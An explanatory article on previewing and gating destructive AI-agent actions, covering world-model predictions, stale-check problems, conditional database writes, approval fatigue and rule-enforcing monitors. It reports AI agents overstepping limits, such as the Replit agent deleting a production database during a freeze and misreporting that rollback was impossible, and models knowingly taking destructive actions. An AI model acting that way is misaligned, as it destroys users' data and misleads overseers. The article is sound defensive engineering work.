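These savings come from stopping calls that would have failed. The check is much less useful for deletions. `rm -rf uploads` assumes that `uploads` exists, so the check stops the command only when there is nothing to delete. Developers could add other assumptions, such as "this folder contains no links" or "this database is staging", but someone would have to decide which ones apply, because they don't follow from the command.

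### Asking a model what would happen

A language model can predict the effect of almost any command, including one for a tool it has never seen. Researchers call a model used this way a language world model. An early example is ToolEmu, a 2023 research system that used a language model to simulate tools. It was built for testing rather than previewing, and let researchers look for dangerous behaviour in agents without connecting them to real bank accounts or servers.

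*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) describes how such a simulator handles one action:

1. It checks that the action exists for the chosen object.
2. It checks any conditions that must hold first.
3. It works out the result from the current state and the rules of the simulated world.
4. It updates its record of the state, so that later answers agree with the change.
5. It returns the response that the agent would receive.

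In that project, people had written down the effects of every action, and the model only had to apply them. Previewing the shop's DELETE would be harder because the model would need the cascade rule for step 3, as well as the addresses and orders themselves to count the 180 customers and 900 orders that would be lost.

A model without access to the data can still produce a number. The programming tutorial *dry run* has a model propose a command, predict its effects and rate its irreversibility from 1 to 5. For a statement deleting users who signed up more than 30 days ago, the model predicted that "approximately 1000 rows" would be deleted, although there was no database to read. It rated emailing 50 customers less irreversible (1) than adding a line to a notes file (2), even though a sent email can't be unsent. The tutorial used Llama 3.3, an old model, and only a few tasks, but a better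 model couldn't have known the number of rows either.

Predicting a tool's output is also different from predicting its effect. As *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out, deleting a file can change the environment without producing informative output. A successful `rm` normally prints nothing, so a simulator could predict its output perfectly without showing what the command would delete.

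### How accurate the predictions are

An agent can use a simulator to find a good action or to check one it has already chosen. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the simulator's value in both cases depends on how closely it matches the real environment. In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) measured how closely 20 models did so. In each of 1,632 tasks, the model saw a history of actions and responses and had to predict the response to a final action. The real responses came from running the actions in programs, games and business tools.

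The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 49.57% of the tasks right. On average, the models got 43.49% right when the final action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only objects named in it, and 5.10% when it also changed other objects, as the shop's DELETE does with the orders. GPT-6 Astra got 34.29% of that last group right.

The 5.10% overstates the difficulty of indirect effects. At least 945 of the 977 tasks in this group are long artificial audits, in which one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong and the relevant facts may lie hundreds of steps back. On the group's 14 tasks with a short history, the models succeeded about 40% of the time. Four Claude models also refused many tasks, mostly because of safeguards against hacking, and Saban and colleagues counted refusals as failures.

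Wrong predictions often look right. GPT-6 Astra and several other models almost always answered in the correct format, so most of their errors were factual. In one game, a model predicted that crafting an item would succeed, although earlier actions had already used up the quota.

Two studies of ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and other records, examine a problem closer to the shop's. Companies add their own rules to the platform, and one change can trigger several others. In an example from *World of Workflows* by Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), giving an employee too many devices lowers their security clearance, which makes the system take devices away. Models from late 2025 predicted such changes with less than 30% accuracy.

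Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) asked why in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* They measured the overlap between predicted and real changes by dividing the number of correct predictions by the number of changes that were predicted, real or both. If a model predicted that the shop's 180 customers would be deleted but missed the deletion of the 900 orders, its overlap would be 180 / 1,080, or 17%, counting each row as one change.

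| What the four frontier models had | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The action and the tables, but not the company's rules | 10–11% |
| The ability to look up the rules in the live system | 30–32% |
| The relevant rules, supplied in the prompt | 38–42% |

Missing rules were therefore a large part of the problem. A smaller analysis scored only whether models predicted which fields would change, ignoring the new values. Without the rules, models scored 56% to 58% on the table named in the action, but at most 4% on changes that rules caused in other tables. When the models could look up the rules, their score on changes in other tables rose to between 62% and 65%.

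Even with every relevant rule in the prompt, the models made errors that would make a deletion preview dangerous. In two cases that Nair and colleagues examined by hand, a model predicted 75% and 85% of the changes from the first two rules in a chain, but only 4% to 11% of those from later rules. It also tended to assume that a rule affected one record per table. A preview with that error might show one order being deleted when the action would delete hundreds.

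### What an agent learns from its own predictions

Predictions can help an agent even when they are inaccurate. WebDreamer, which has a model predict the result of each possible click on a website, raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate on one benchmark from 26.0% to 37.0%. Chen and Chen (2026) report this figure in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* and ask whether such gains come from predicting the environment.

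Their agents played ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects. At each of 1,590 decision points, the agent had four possible actions, one of which was impossible at that moment. The model wrote a note predicting the result of each action, then rated each action from 1 to 9 with its note in view. Chen and Chen kept everything else the same and replaced the notes. A planning program with full knowledge of the game determined the best action. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

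| Note next to each action | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral text of the same length (a placebo) | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Its predictions, attached to the wrong actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| What would really happen | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

True notes helped the models and misplaced ones hurt them, so the models used the notes. But their own predictions were no more useful than the placebo. Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. The larger models identified most impossible actions, but mainly those they would have rated lowest without a note.

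Over 134 whole games, however, Qwen won 81.3% without notes and 90.3% with its own predictions, about as many as with true results (88.8%). Yet when it followed a prediction that an object would be in a new place, the object was missing two times out of three. Notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen at a location raised the win rate to 87.3%, two thirds of the gain from predictions. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions help mostly by reminding the agent of information already in its long history, which saves it from searching for it. The evidence for this is weaker with Gemma, because its predictions helped but the reminders made no clear difference.

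The study used small models and a game without irreversible actions. A reminder could still prevent some deletions, for example if an agent read early in a session that a folder held the only backup but later lost track of that fact. A reminder can't help if the agent never had the relevant information.

### When the prediction repeats the mistake

An agent that misunderstands its target will probably repeat the mistake when predicting the effect. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly believes that only test accounts have "test" in their addresses. Asked what its DELETE would do, it predicts that the command will remove the 120 test accounts. The employee expects that number, so the mistaken prediction seems to confirm that the command is correct. If the PocketOS agent did assume that its deletion would affect only staging, it would have predicted that effect.

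One of Chen and Chen's examples shows how this happens. The Llama agent was at a bin where it had just seen the CD it needed, and it first rated picking up the CD highest. It then predicted that going to the bin would reveal the CD, although the agent was already there and the game would have returned "Nothing happens." The prediction raised the rating of this useless move from 6.82 to 7.47, above the rating for picking up the CD. When the note contained the true result instead, the useless move's rating fell to 5.04.

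A checker's general accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the cases the agent gets wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent picks the wrong target in 50 of 1,000 deletions. A checker that catches four out of five of these mistakes leaves 10 undetected. One that repeats the agent's misunderstanding nine times out of ten leaves 45, and in each of those cases its prediction agrees with the agent's plan.

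### Independent models and fresh readings

Chen and Chen had a different model make the prediction, which helped only when that model was better at recognising impossible actions. Qwen's predictions raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points but did not help Gemma, which was already as good as Qwen at this. Llama's predictions made both larger models worse.

*Coarse Intent, Fine Physics* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) gives better evidence for the reply. GPT-6 Astra had to push a T-shaped block into position, and a separate model trained to predict such movements showed it where the block would go. With these forecasts, it solved 16 of 21 tasks in one run, compared with 10 without them, and all 21 in another, compared with 12. It also saw extra images after each move, so the forecasts may not explain the whole gain. The physics of a block also stays the same across tasks, whereas each company's databases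 have their own rules.

Nair and colleagues trained models on recorded changes from ServiceNow installations. With the rules supplied, two of these models scored 82% and 92% on data like their training data, but only about 40% on unfamiliar tables and rules. Using many models doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. All 20 models in *GlobeBench* failed the same 631 of its 1,632 tasks. If the agent has misunderstood what it is about to do, a second model that reads only the agent's summary, such as "delete the unused staging volume", starts from the same misunderstanding. The second model needs the actual command and its own access to the system.

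The evidence is stronger for reading the current state. Seeing the true results improved all three models' choices in ALFWorld, and looking up the live rules roughly tripled the overlap on ServiceNow. StateMirror's checks don't depend on the agent's prediction, because they start from the command and the current files. In the shop example, a count of the matching customers returns 180, however confidently the agent predicted 120.

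A reading helps only if it covers what the agent is wrong about. An agent that is sure it is working on staging has no reason to check which environment it is in, and an agent whose account lacks permission to read the rules still has to guess. Agents also make poor use of help they have to request. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents choose at each step whether to simulate an action or carry it out, and found that the agents rarely used the simulator well.

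A prediction can still suggest what to check. A model may predict from general knowledge of databases that deleting customers could also delete their orders, and the agent can then look up the cascade rule and count the orders. If the prediction is wrong, the shop has wasted one query. The model may also miss this risk, so it is safer for the harness to run a fixed set of read-only checks before every deletion, starting with the server's address and the environment's name.

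## Changes between the preview and the real run

Even a preview based on live data can be out of date a moment later. If the data changes before the commit, the agent acts on a state that nobody has reviewed. Programmers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) defines it for agents as a gap between reading or checking something in one step and relying on it in the next, during which someone may have changed it.

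Lilienthal and Hong's benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, contains 66 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks that each need at least two tool calls. They went through the correct calls for each task by hand and found that in 56 tasks, an early result could go out of date before the agent used it. The count doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

### A correct list and a wrong deletion

Suppose the shop's employee asks the agent to delete only those test accounts that have no orders.

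| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent lists 80 test accounts without orders |
| 10:01 | The harness asks the employee, who is in a meeting, to approve the list |
| 10:20 | A colleague uses test account 57 to enter a customer's telephone order |
| 10:45 | The employee checks the list and approves it |
| 10:46 | The agent deletes the 80 accounts, and the cascade deletes the telephone order |

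The list was correct at 10:00, and the employee read it carefully. The agent deleted by identifier, so it removed exactly the accounts on the list, but one of them was no longer empty.

Asking a person for approval protects against many mistakes, but a slow review leaves more time for something to change between the preview and the real run. Suppose relevant changes happen at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance of at least one during a gap of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/10). That is about 0.006% if the agent commits two seconds after the preview, 7% after 45 minutes and 80% if the request waits overnight for 16 hours.

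A delay of this kind contributed to a large outage at Amazon in October 2025, with no AI agent involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the system that maintains the address records programs use to find DynamoDB, a database service. One program wrote plans for these records, and several others applied them. Before applying a plan, these programs checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. One of them was unusually slow, and by the time it reached DynamoDB's main record, another had applied a much newer plan. The slow program overwrote that plan with its old one. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan because of its age, which removed every address from the record. Customers had errors for almost three hours, and engineers had to repair the records by hand.

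One remedy is to shorten the gap between the check and the action. Lilienthal and Hong cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds by combining pairs of tool calls into single calls, so that the model didn't have to read one result before requesting the next step. This doesn't suit previews, because someone has to read them before the commit, so a preview needs a second check at the moment of the commit.

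### Three checks at the moment of the write

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compare three such checks. In their main example, an agent wants to promote a snapshot, that is, to make a stored copy of some data the official one. When the agent reads the snapshot's record, the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it, and the rules allow promotion. The record is at version 17, and the version number rises whenever the record changes.

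The strictest check blocks the write if anything has changed. The database keeps one counter for all changes, and the harness notes its value when the agent reads the record. If the value was 902, the statement would be:

```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 5 AND (SELECT last_value FROM change_counter) = 902;
```

A version check blocks the write only if this particular record has changed:

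```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 5 AND version = 17;
```

A condition check uses no counter. It tests again whether the facts that make the promotion safe are still true:

```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 5 AND validation = 'PASSED' AND promoted = false
  AND policy = 'ALLOWED' AND integrity = 'OK';
```

These statements use ordinary columns for readability, whereas Zheng and colleagues store the facts together in one JSON column. The three checks respond differently to changes made before the write:

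| Change before the write | Any-change check | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation, and its version rises to 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit number in the record changes, and its version rises to 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A program writes a monitoring note elsewhere, and the version stays at 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe, so only the condition check gives the right answer in all three cases.

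When a statement is blocked, PostgreSQL finds no matching row and reports `UPDATE 0` rather than an error. The harness has to count that zero as a refusal, because an agent that checks only for errors would treat the promotion as successful.

The check has to be part of the write. If the harness ran a SELECT and then an UPDATE without conditions, the data could still change between the two. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* explains that under the default settings, an UPDATE waits for any other transaction that is changing the row to finish, then tests the WHERE clause again on the new version of the row. A DELETE works the same way.

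Version checks also exist outside databases. Amazon's S3 storage gives each object an ETag, a short value identifying its current content. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports conditional deletes in S3 general purpose buckets* (2025), a program can send the ETag with a delete request, and S3 deletes the object only if the value still matches. If the shop's agent lists an old product photo and a colleague then uploads a new one under the same name, S3 rejects a delete request that carries the old ETag. The storage owner can also require an ETag. Programs can send `*` instead, but AWS's *How to perform conditional deletes* explains that this only checks that the object exists, so it would not protect the new photo.

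Some services loosen their version tags to avoid needless refusals. Google's *Resource freshness validation*, a rule for designers of its APIs, allows "weak" tags, which can stay the same when a resource changes in a way the service considers unimportant. The person who reviewed the preview may consider the same change important.

### How well the checks worked

Zheng and colleagues built a test system called ShiftGuard around sixteen operations, such as restarting a job, promoting a snapshot, deleting a file and granting someone a role. For each operation, they paired harmful changes with harmless ones to see whether a check stopped the write when it should and allowed it otherwise.

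Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, then stored them and ran the same ones through every check. They also carried out the sixteen operations on a real PostgreSQL database, using a script that always proposed the correct action for the state it had read. In this test, another process made its change just before the write, the worst possible moment. A separate program then inspected what the database had stored.

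The scripted part had 3,520 trials for each method. In 1,600 of them the change was harmful, in another 1,600 it was harmless, and in 320 nothing changed.

| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Any-change check | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
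| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Safe outcomes include cases where the check blocked the agent but the other process had already achieved the same result.

The test's design determines several of these figures. The separate check failed in every trial with a harmful change, 45.5% of the total, because Zheng and colleagues placed each change between the check and the write. The version check blocked 80% of harmless changes because 80% of them altered the record itself. Neither figure estimates what would happen in a company.

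In a second experiment on PostgreSQL, the changes arrived at random times. With a separate check, at most 0.2% of attempts resulted in unsafe writes, because only a fraction of a millisecond passed between the check and the write. Checking again immediately before a deletion is therefore much better than relying on an old preview, even if the tool can't include the check in the write.

With random timing, a longer delay also made writes without a check more likely to be unsafe. When sixteen processes were making changes, one in ten of which were harmless, these writes were unsafe in 9.2% of attempts if the agent waited 0.05 seconds and in 66.0% if it waited 0.3 seconds. Each process made about twenty changes a second, far more than most records receive, but a human reviewer also takes far longer than 0.3 seconds.

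Checks that block actions needlessly become a problem on busy systems. When 70% of the changes were harmless and the agent waited 0.3 seconds, it completed its action safely in 77.8% of attempts with the condition check, 33.5% with the version check and 3.5% with the any-change check. Customers in the shop place orders almost constantly, so an any-change check would almost never allow a deletion that had waited 45 minutes for approval.

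### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The condition check covers only the facts that someone has included in the statement. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions left out:

- Someone starts using a file that the agent is about to delete.
- The approval for a new role expires.
- Someone promotes a newer snapshot of the same data.
- Another process starts replacing the same password or key.
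- The shared allowance of computing capacity runs out before the agent enlarges a job.

The condition check let all five through in every trial. The version and any-change checks stopped the three that altered the record: the expired approval, the newer snapshot and the other replacement. They missed the file's new user and the exhausted allowance because the test system stored these facts in other tables, and its counter did not record changes there.

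The choice between a version check and a condition check depends on which mistake would do more harm. A version check can block a safe action, which then needs another preview and another approval, whereas a condition check can let data be lost if someone forgot a condition. The version check is usually better for a rare deletion of a record that seldom changes, because nobody has to anticipate every hazard. If the record changes every few seconds, a version check would block nearly every attempt, so someone has to write the conditions.

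*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called ATR that combines version checks with condition checks. When the version number changes, ATR tests only the conditions that the change could affect. In the paper's example, an agent that is allowed to refund up to £100 proposes a refund of £80 and waits for a person to approve it.

| Change during the wait | What ATR does |
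|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Updates the name and keeps the refund |
| The limit falls to £90 | Keeps the refund |
| The record no longer lists the product as defective | Makes the agent plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | Blocks the refund |
| Another worker pays the refund | Blocks the refund |

In 210,000 test runs, ATR always chose the intended response. A simpler system that made the agent plan again after every version change did so needlessly in all 84,000 runs where the change was harmless. But the runs repeat only 15 cases, and Lyu and colleagues wrote both the conditions and the correct answers. The tests show that ATR applies its rules correctly, but they don't show that developers would think of the right rules.

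### Conditions in another table or system

A version check on the customer table would not have saved the telephone order in the shop's timeline, because the colleague added a row to the orders table and the record for account 57 did not change. The agent could instead add a condition to its DELETE that skips any account with an order, but this can also fail.

Zheng and colleagues tested the same situation with a file and a table of references to it. A DELETE-like statement that checked the reference table correctly left the file alone when another process had already committed a new reference. But when the other process was still adding the reference as the statement began, the statement marked the file as deleted in all 100 trials. PostgreSQL rechecks the row it is about to change, but it reads other rows as they were when the statement started, so it missed the new reference.

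The remedy was to lock the file's record first and check for references in a new statement. The process that adds references must take the same lock. This prevented the deletion in all 100 trials and added about 0.2 milliseconds. The shop's agent could do the same:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT id FROM customers WHERE id IN (17, 18, 57, ...) FOR UPDATE;
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE id IN (17, 18, 57, ...)
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM orders
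                  WHERE orders.customer_id = customers.id);
COMMIT;
```

`FOR UPDATE` locks the 80 accounts. PostgreSQL also locks a customer's row while someone adds an order that refers to it. The SELECT therefore waits for any unfinished order, and new orders for these accounts wait until the deletion is over. The DELETE then skips account 57 because of the telephone order and reports `DELETE 79`. If the harness should delete either all 80 accounts or none, it can roll back when the count isn't 80. The locks last only for these few statements, not for the 45-minute review.

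Such a lock isn't available if the relevant fact is in another system. In the refund example, a separate company policy program may set the limit, and lowering that limit doesn't change the order's version. Zheng and colleagues tested a method that checked permission in a separate service before writing to the database. In 9.1% of all trials, it made an unsafe write because someone withdrew the permission just after the check. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the system making the payment should also check the policy's version, or that the agent should reserve the amount in advance. If neither is possible, they recommend blocking irreversible actions.

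### Why the harness should keep the version number

A version check compares the record's current version with the one the agent saw. The model can write the version number the agent saw into its tool call, or the harness can record it when it carries out the read. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods using the frozen proposals and found that 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when the model supplied the number, and none did when the harness supplied it.

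The failures occurred when a model wrote the wrong version number. For example, the record might show version 17 while the model writes 18. If the snapshot then fails validation, its version rises to 18, and the check passes because the numbers match.

All of the 4.9% comes from Phi-4-mini, which wrote the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals. The other two models copied the version number reliably enough to cause no unsafe writes in this set. In a further test with the larger Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Frontier models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a harness that carries out the read can easily store the number itself, so there is no reason to accept the risk.

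### What agents do after a refusal

An agent whose write fails may simply retry it. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations after an action was blocked, in 1,839 cases where retrying was always unsafe.

| What the agent learned | Tried again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
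| A condition had failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

Llama-3.2-3B accounts for much of the difference. It tried again in 86.7% of cases when it had the current data but was told only that the version had changed, compared with less than 10% for each of the other models. A clear explanation helped it too, reducing its rate to 4.6%.

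Retries are a weakness of version checks. If the agent reads the failed snapshot again, the harness records version 18, and the next attempt passes the check although the snapshot is still invalid. A condition check would block the retry as well. A harness that relies on versions should therefore require a new preview and approval after every refusal, instead of letting the agent fetch the latest version number and retry.

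### One-time confirmation tokens

A confirmation token ties a real run to a specific preview. *Signal Danger*, part of a guide to designing command-line tools for agents, describes a dry run that returns its findings with a one-time code, such as `8f3a9b`. The real command runs only if it includes `--confirm=8f3a9b`. An agent can add a fixed setting such as `__confirm: true` without running a preview, but it must run one to get the code.

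The token shows only that a preview took place, since an agent can copy the token from one call into the next without considering the preview's findings. The guide therefore recommends that a person or a program outside the model inspect the preview before passing the token on.

A token also doesn't guarantee that the data is unchanged. If the shop's tool checked only that the code was valid, the employee's approval at 10:45 would still have led to the loss of the telephone order. How much a token protects depends on what the tool stores with it:

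- If the tool stores the exact operation and its targets, the agent can't preview the deletion of one account and use the token to delete another.
- If it stores the version of each target, it can refuse the commit when one of them has changed.
- If it stores the conditions that the reviewer relied on, such as "no orders", it can test them again within the write.
- If it stores an expiry time, an old approval stops working. A limit of ten minutes would have forced the agent to make a new list at 10:45, and that list would have left out account 57.

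An expiry time limits the time between the preview and the run, but the data can still change within it. The colleague could have entered the order one minute after the preview. If ten minutes is too short to examine a long list properly, reviewers may also approve it unread to avoid starting again.

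## Who reads the preview and what makes it compulsory

Even an accurate, current preview protects nothing if the person who receives it approves it without reading it. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

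Most approval requests concern routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them for approval, which shows that people are willing to refuse an agent when they can see what it plans to do. Attention alone can't explain why they rejected plans more often than commands, because a plan gives a reader more to disagree with than a single command does.

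### How many dangerous commands people notice

Anthropic also tested directly whether people pay attention to permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

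The testers weren't risking projects of their own, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing the requests with its own automatic check. The requests showed only a command, so the experiment didn't measure how many testers would have refused if they had also seen a list of what it would delete.

Developers report similar habits in their own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of 203 surveyed users of coding agents often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not clearly different from the 67% among everyone else. The share was higher among developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those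 who hadn't (43%).

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have started approving out of habit, but they also spent longer on their later reviews, and the agents may have improved.

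### Frequency, length and missing context

People who face too many approval requests often turn them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all requests disabled. Zhong and colleagues found that in 80 of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, the user had turned on automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a harness should not treat it as permission to decide alone next time.

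Length also makes previews hard to read. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half of the developers found it difficult to review changes that were large or spanned several files, and 69% agreed that they could not keep up with the agents' output by reading line by line. A list of 180 customers is short by comparison, but an employee who skims only the first screen could still miss the 60 real ones.

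Even a careful reader can't judge a command without enough context, as with the harmless-looking `cargo build`. Zhong and colleagues attribute 31 of the 290 reports to requests that didn't tell the user enough.

In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without scrutiny. Seeing the changes seems to help, but these developers may simply be more cautious, and all the survey's figures are self-reported.

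### Putting the losses first

A good summary lets a hurried reader find the mistake in the first few lines. For the shop's faulty DELETE, the harness could show this:

```
PRODUCTION database "shop"
Deletes 900 orders
Deletes 180 customers (the request said 120)
Undo: needs an administrator; last night's backup lacks today's orders
Full list: 180 customers, most recent buyers first
```

The environment comes first because every other line can look right even on the wrong system. The orders come before the customers because nobody asked to delete the orders. The number from the request is next to the actual count so the reader doesn't have to remember it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action is recoverable, so the preview includes a line about undoing. Sorting by recent purchases puts the real customers at the top of the list.

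The harness should fill in these lines from database query results. If the agent writes the summary, it can repeat its own misunderstanding. At DataTalks.Club, the person approving the plan relied on the agent's reassuring explanation and didn't read the plan itself. The argument for this layout rests on such incidents, because none of the studies above compared layouts.

### Whether agents check first without being made to

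Agents sometimes check what they are about to delete, but checking doesn't always stop them. In an incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in Git). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete those. The list may have been accurate, but the agent never asked whether the user meant the shared branches or only the local ones.

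Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tried to train better habits into small models. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool declares one of four effects:

| Effect | What the tool does | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates from its inputs | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Don't call it for a value already known |
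| Read | Looks at data | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move a meeting | Read the current data first |
| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or spends money | Delete a meeting, send an email | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

The model doesn't normally see these labels. Its instructions contain five rules in plain words: get the user's agreement to anything that can't be undone, never create, send or pay for the same thing twice, look up the latest data before changing it, ask for missing information, and use tools only when the task requires them. A program then replays the model's calls and checks them against the labels, without using another model as a judge.

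Instructions alone worked poorly. The untrained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks. It asked for confirmation before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. Kovalenko and Redchych then trained it on 5,976 correct runs in the simulated office and about 15,000 public examples of tool use. They tested it on office tasks, on a harder set with new kinds of task, and on an online shop whose tools were not in the training data.

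| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks solved | 52.6% | 99.2% |
| Harder office tasks solved | 51.7% | 81.5% |
| Rule violations per harder task | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| Shop tasks solved | 74.4% | 82.6% |
| Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shop tasks | 7 | 24 |

The trained model learned to be careful with the office tools but became less careful with unfamiliar ones. When customers wanted to buy something, the trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks. They also tended to change an order's delivery address without reading the order first. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the habit of confirming was tied to particular tool names. Adding the effect labels to the tools' descriptions reduced unconfirmed calls only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. Three other small models showed the same pattern. A company's own deletion tool would be similarly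 unfamiliar, although larger models may carry their habits over to new tools better.

Developers' own tests suggest that newer frontier models are less destructive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives destructive rates of 18% to 25% for that model and 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, in tests that started each model partway through its work. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model recognised these actions as transgressions while taking them. In September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. OpenAI also reported that in a test with difficult or impossible tasks,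 GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when run without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

These rates measure harmful actions, so they don't show how often a model previews a deletion first. The finding about Mythos 5 suggests that better understanding wouldn't prevent every loss, because a model can recognise that an action is out of bounds and take it anyway.

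### An instruction that did not hold

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. Kaya and colleagues recount from Lemkin's reports that the agent deleted the production database during the freeze. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback feature restored the data.

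The freeze was an instruction, so it was only part of the text from which the model produced its next call. A gate checks every call the model produces. Replit could have enforced the freeze by giving the agent a read-only database account, or by having the harness refuse every write until a person ended the freeze.

*Claude Code Complete* (Soldani, 2026), a handbook for users of the tool, also separates advisory instructions from three enforced layers: permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation. According to Soldani, writing a company's standards into an agent's instruction file only documents an intention. The handbook also advises trusting observed evidence over an agent's closing statement. This advice applies to Lemkin's case, in which the agent ruled out a rollback.

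### Requiring a read before a deletion

A gate can demand that an agent look at an object before deleting it. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, express such demands as rules about the order of tool calls. One of their rules for an online shop says that for every call *c* that deletes a product, there must be an earlier call *c′* that fetched the details of the same product:

∀ c: delete_product. ∃ c′: get_product. c′ ≺ c ∧ id(c′) = id(c)

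The sign ≺ means "happened before". Soteria checks the rule twice. Before the agent starts, a model writes a plan with all its branches, and a program verifier tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. If the proof fails, the model gets the reason and revises the plan. The second check takes place while the agent works:

1. The agent proposes to delete product 57.
2. A monitor adds this call to its record of all completed calls.
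3. It searches the record for an earlier `get_product` call with the identifier 57.
4. If there is none, it blocks the deletion and names the missing step. The agent can then fetch the product and try again.

The monitor compares recorded values, so it needs no language model and takes almost no time. He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four models. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of them, completed a task without breaking a rule:

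| Tasks | Best result without Soteria | With Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail orders | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and terminals | 11.6% | 18.6% |

No run with Soteria broke a rule. This is partly by design, because the monitor blocks calls using the same rules that He and colleagues used for scoring, and they corrected and added some of those rules while auditing the results. The monitor was still essential because agents departed from their plans. When two smaller models had verified plans but no monitor, only 80% and 58% of their airline runs obeyed every rule.

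Enforcement also reduced the share of file and document tasks that Opus 4.6 completed, from 30.2% without any guardrail (counting runs with violations as successes) to 18.6% with Soteria. It raised the cost per airline task from $0.32 to $0.80.

### What an ordering rule can't prove

The monitor can check that the agent did a read, but not that it interpreted the result correctly. Some rules don't even require the read to be relevant. Soteria's rule for deleting a file accepts an earlier listing of any folder, so an agent that listed `photos` at the start of a session could delete a file from `accounts` an hour later.

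The shop's faulty DELETE would pass all six of Soteria's database rules. The relevant ones require the agent to list the tables before running a query and to include a WHERE clause in every deletion. The agent could list the tables, see `customers` and `orders`, and then delete 180 customers and 900 orders.

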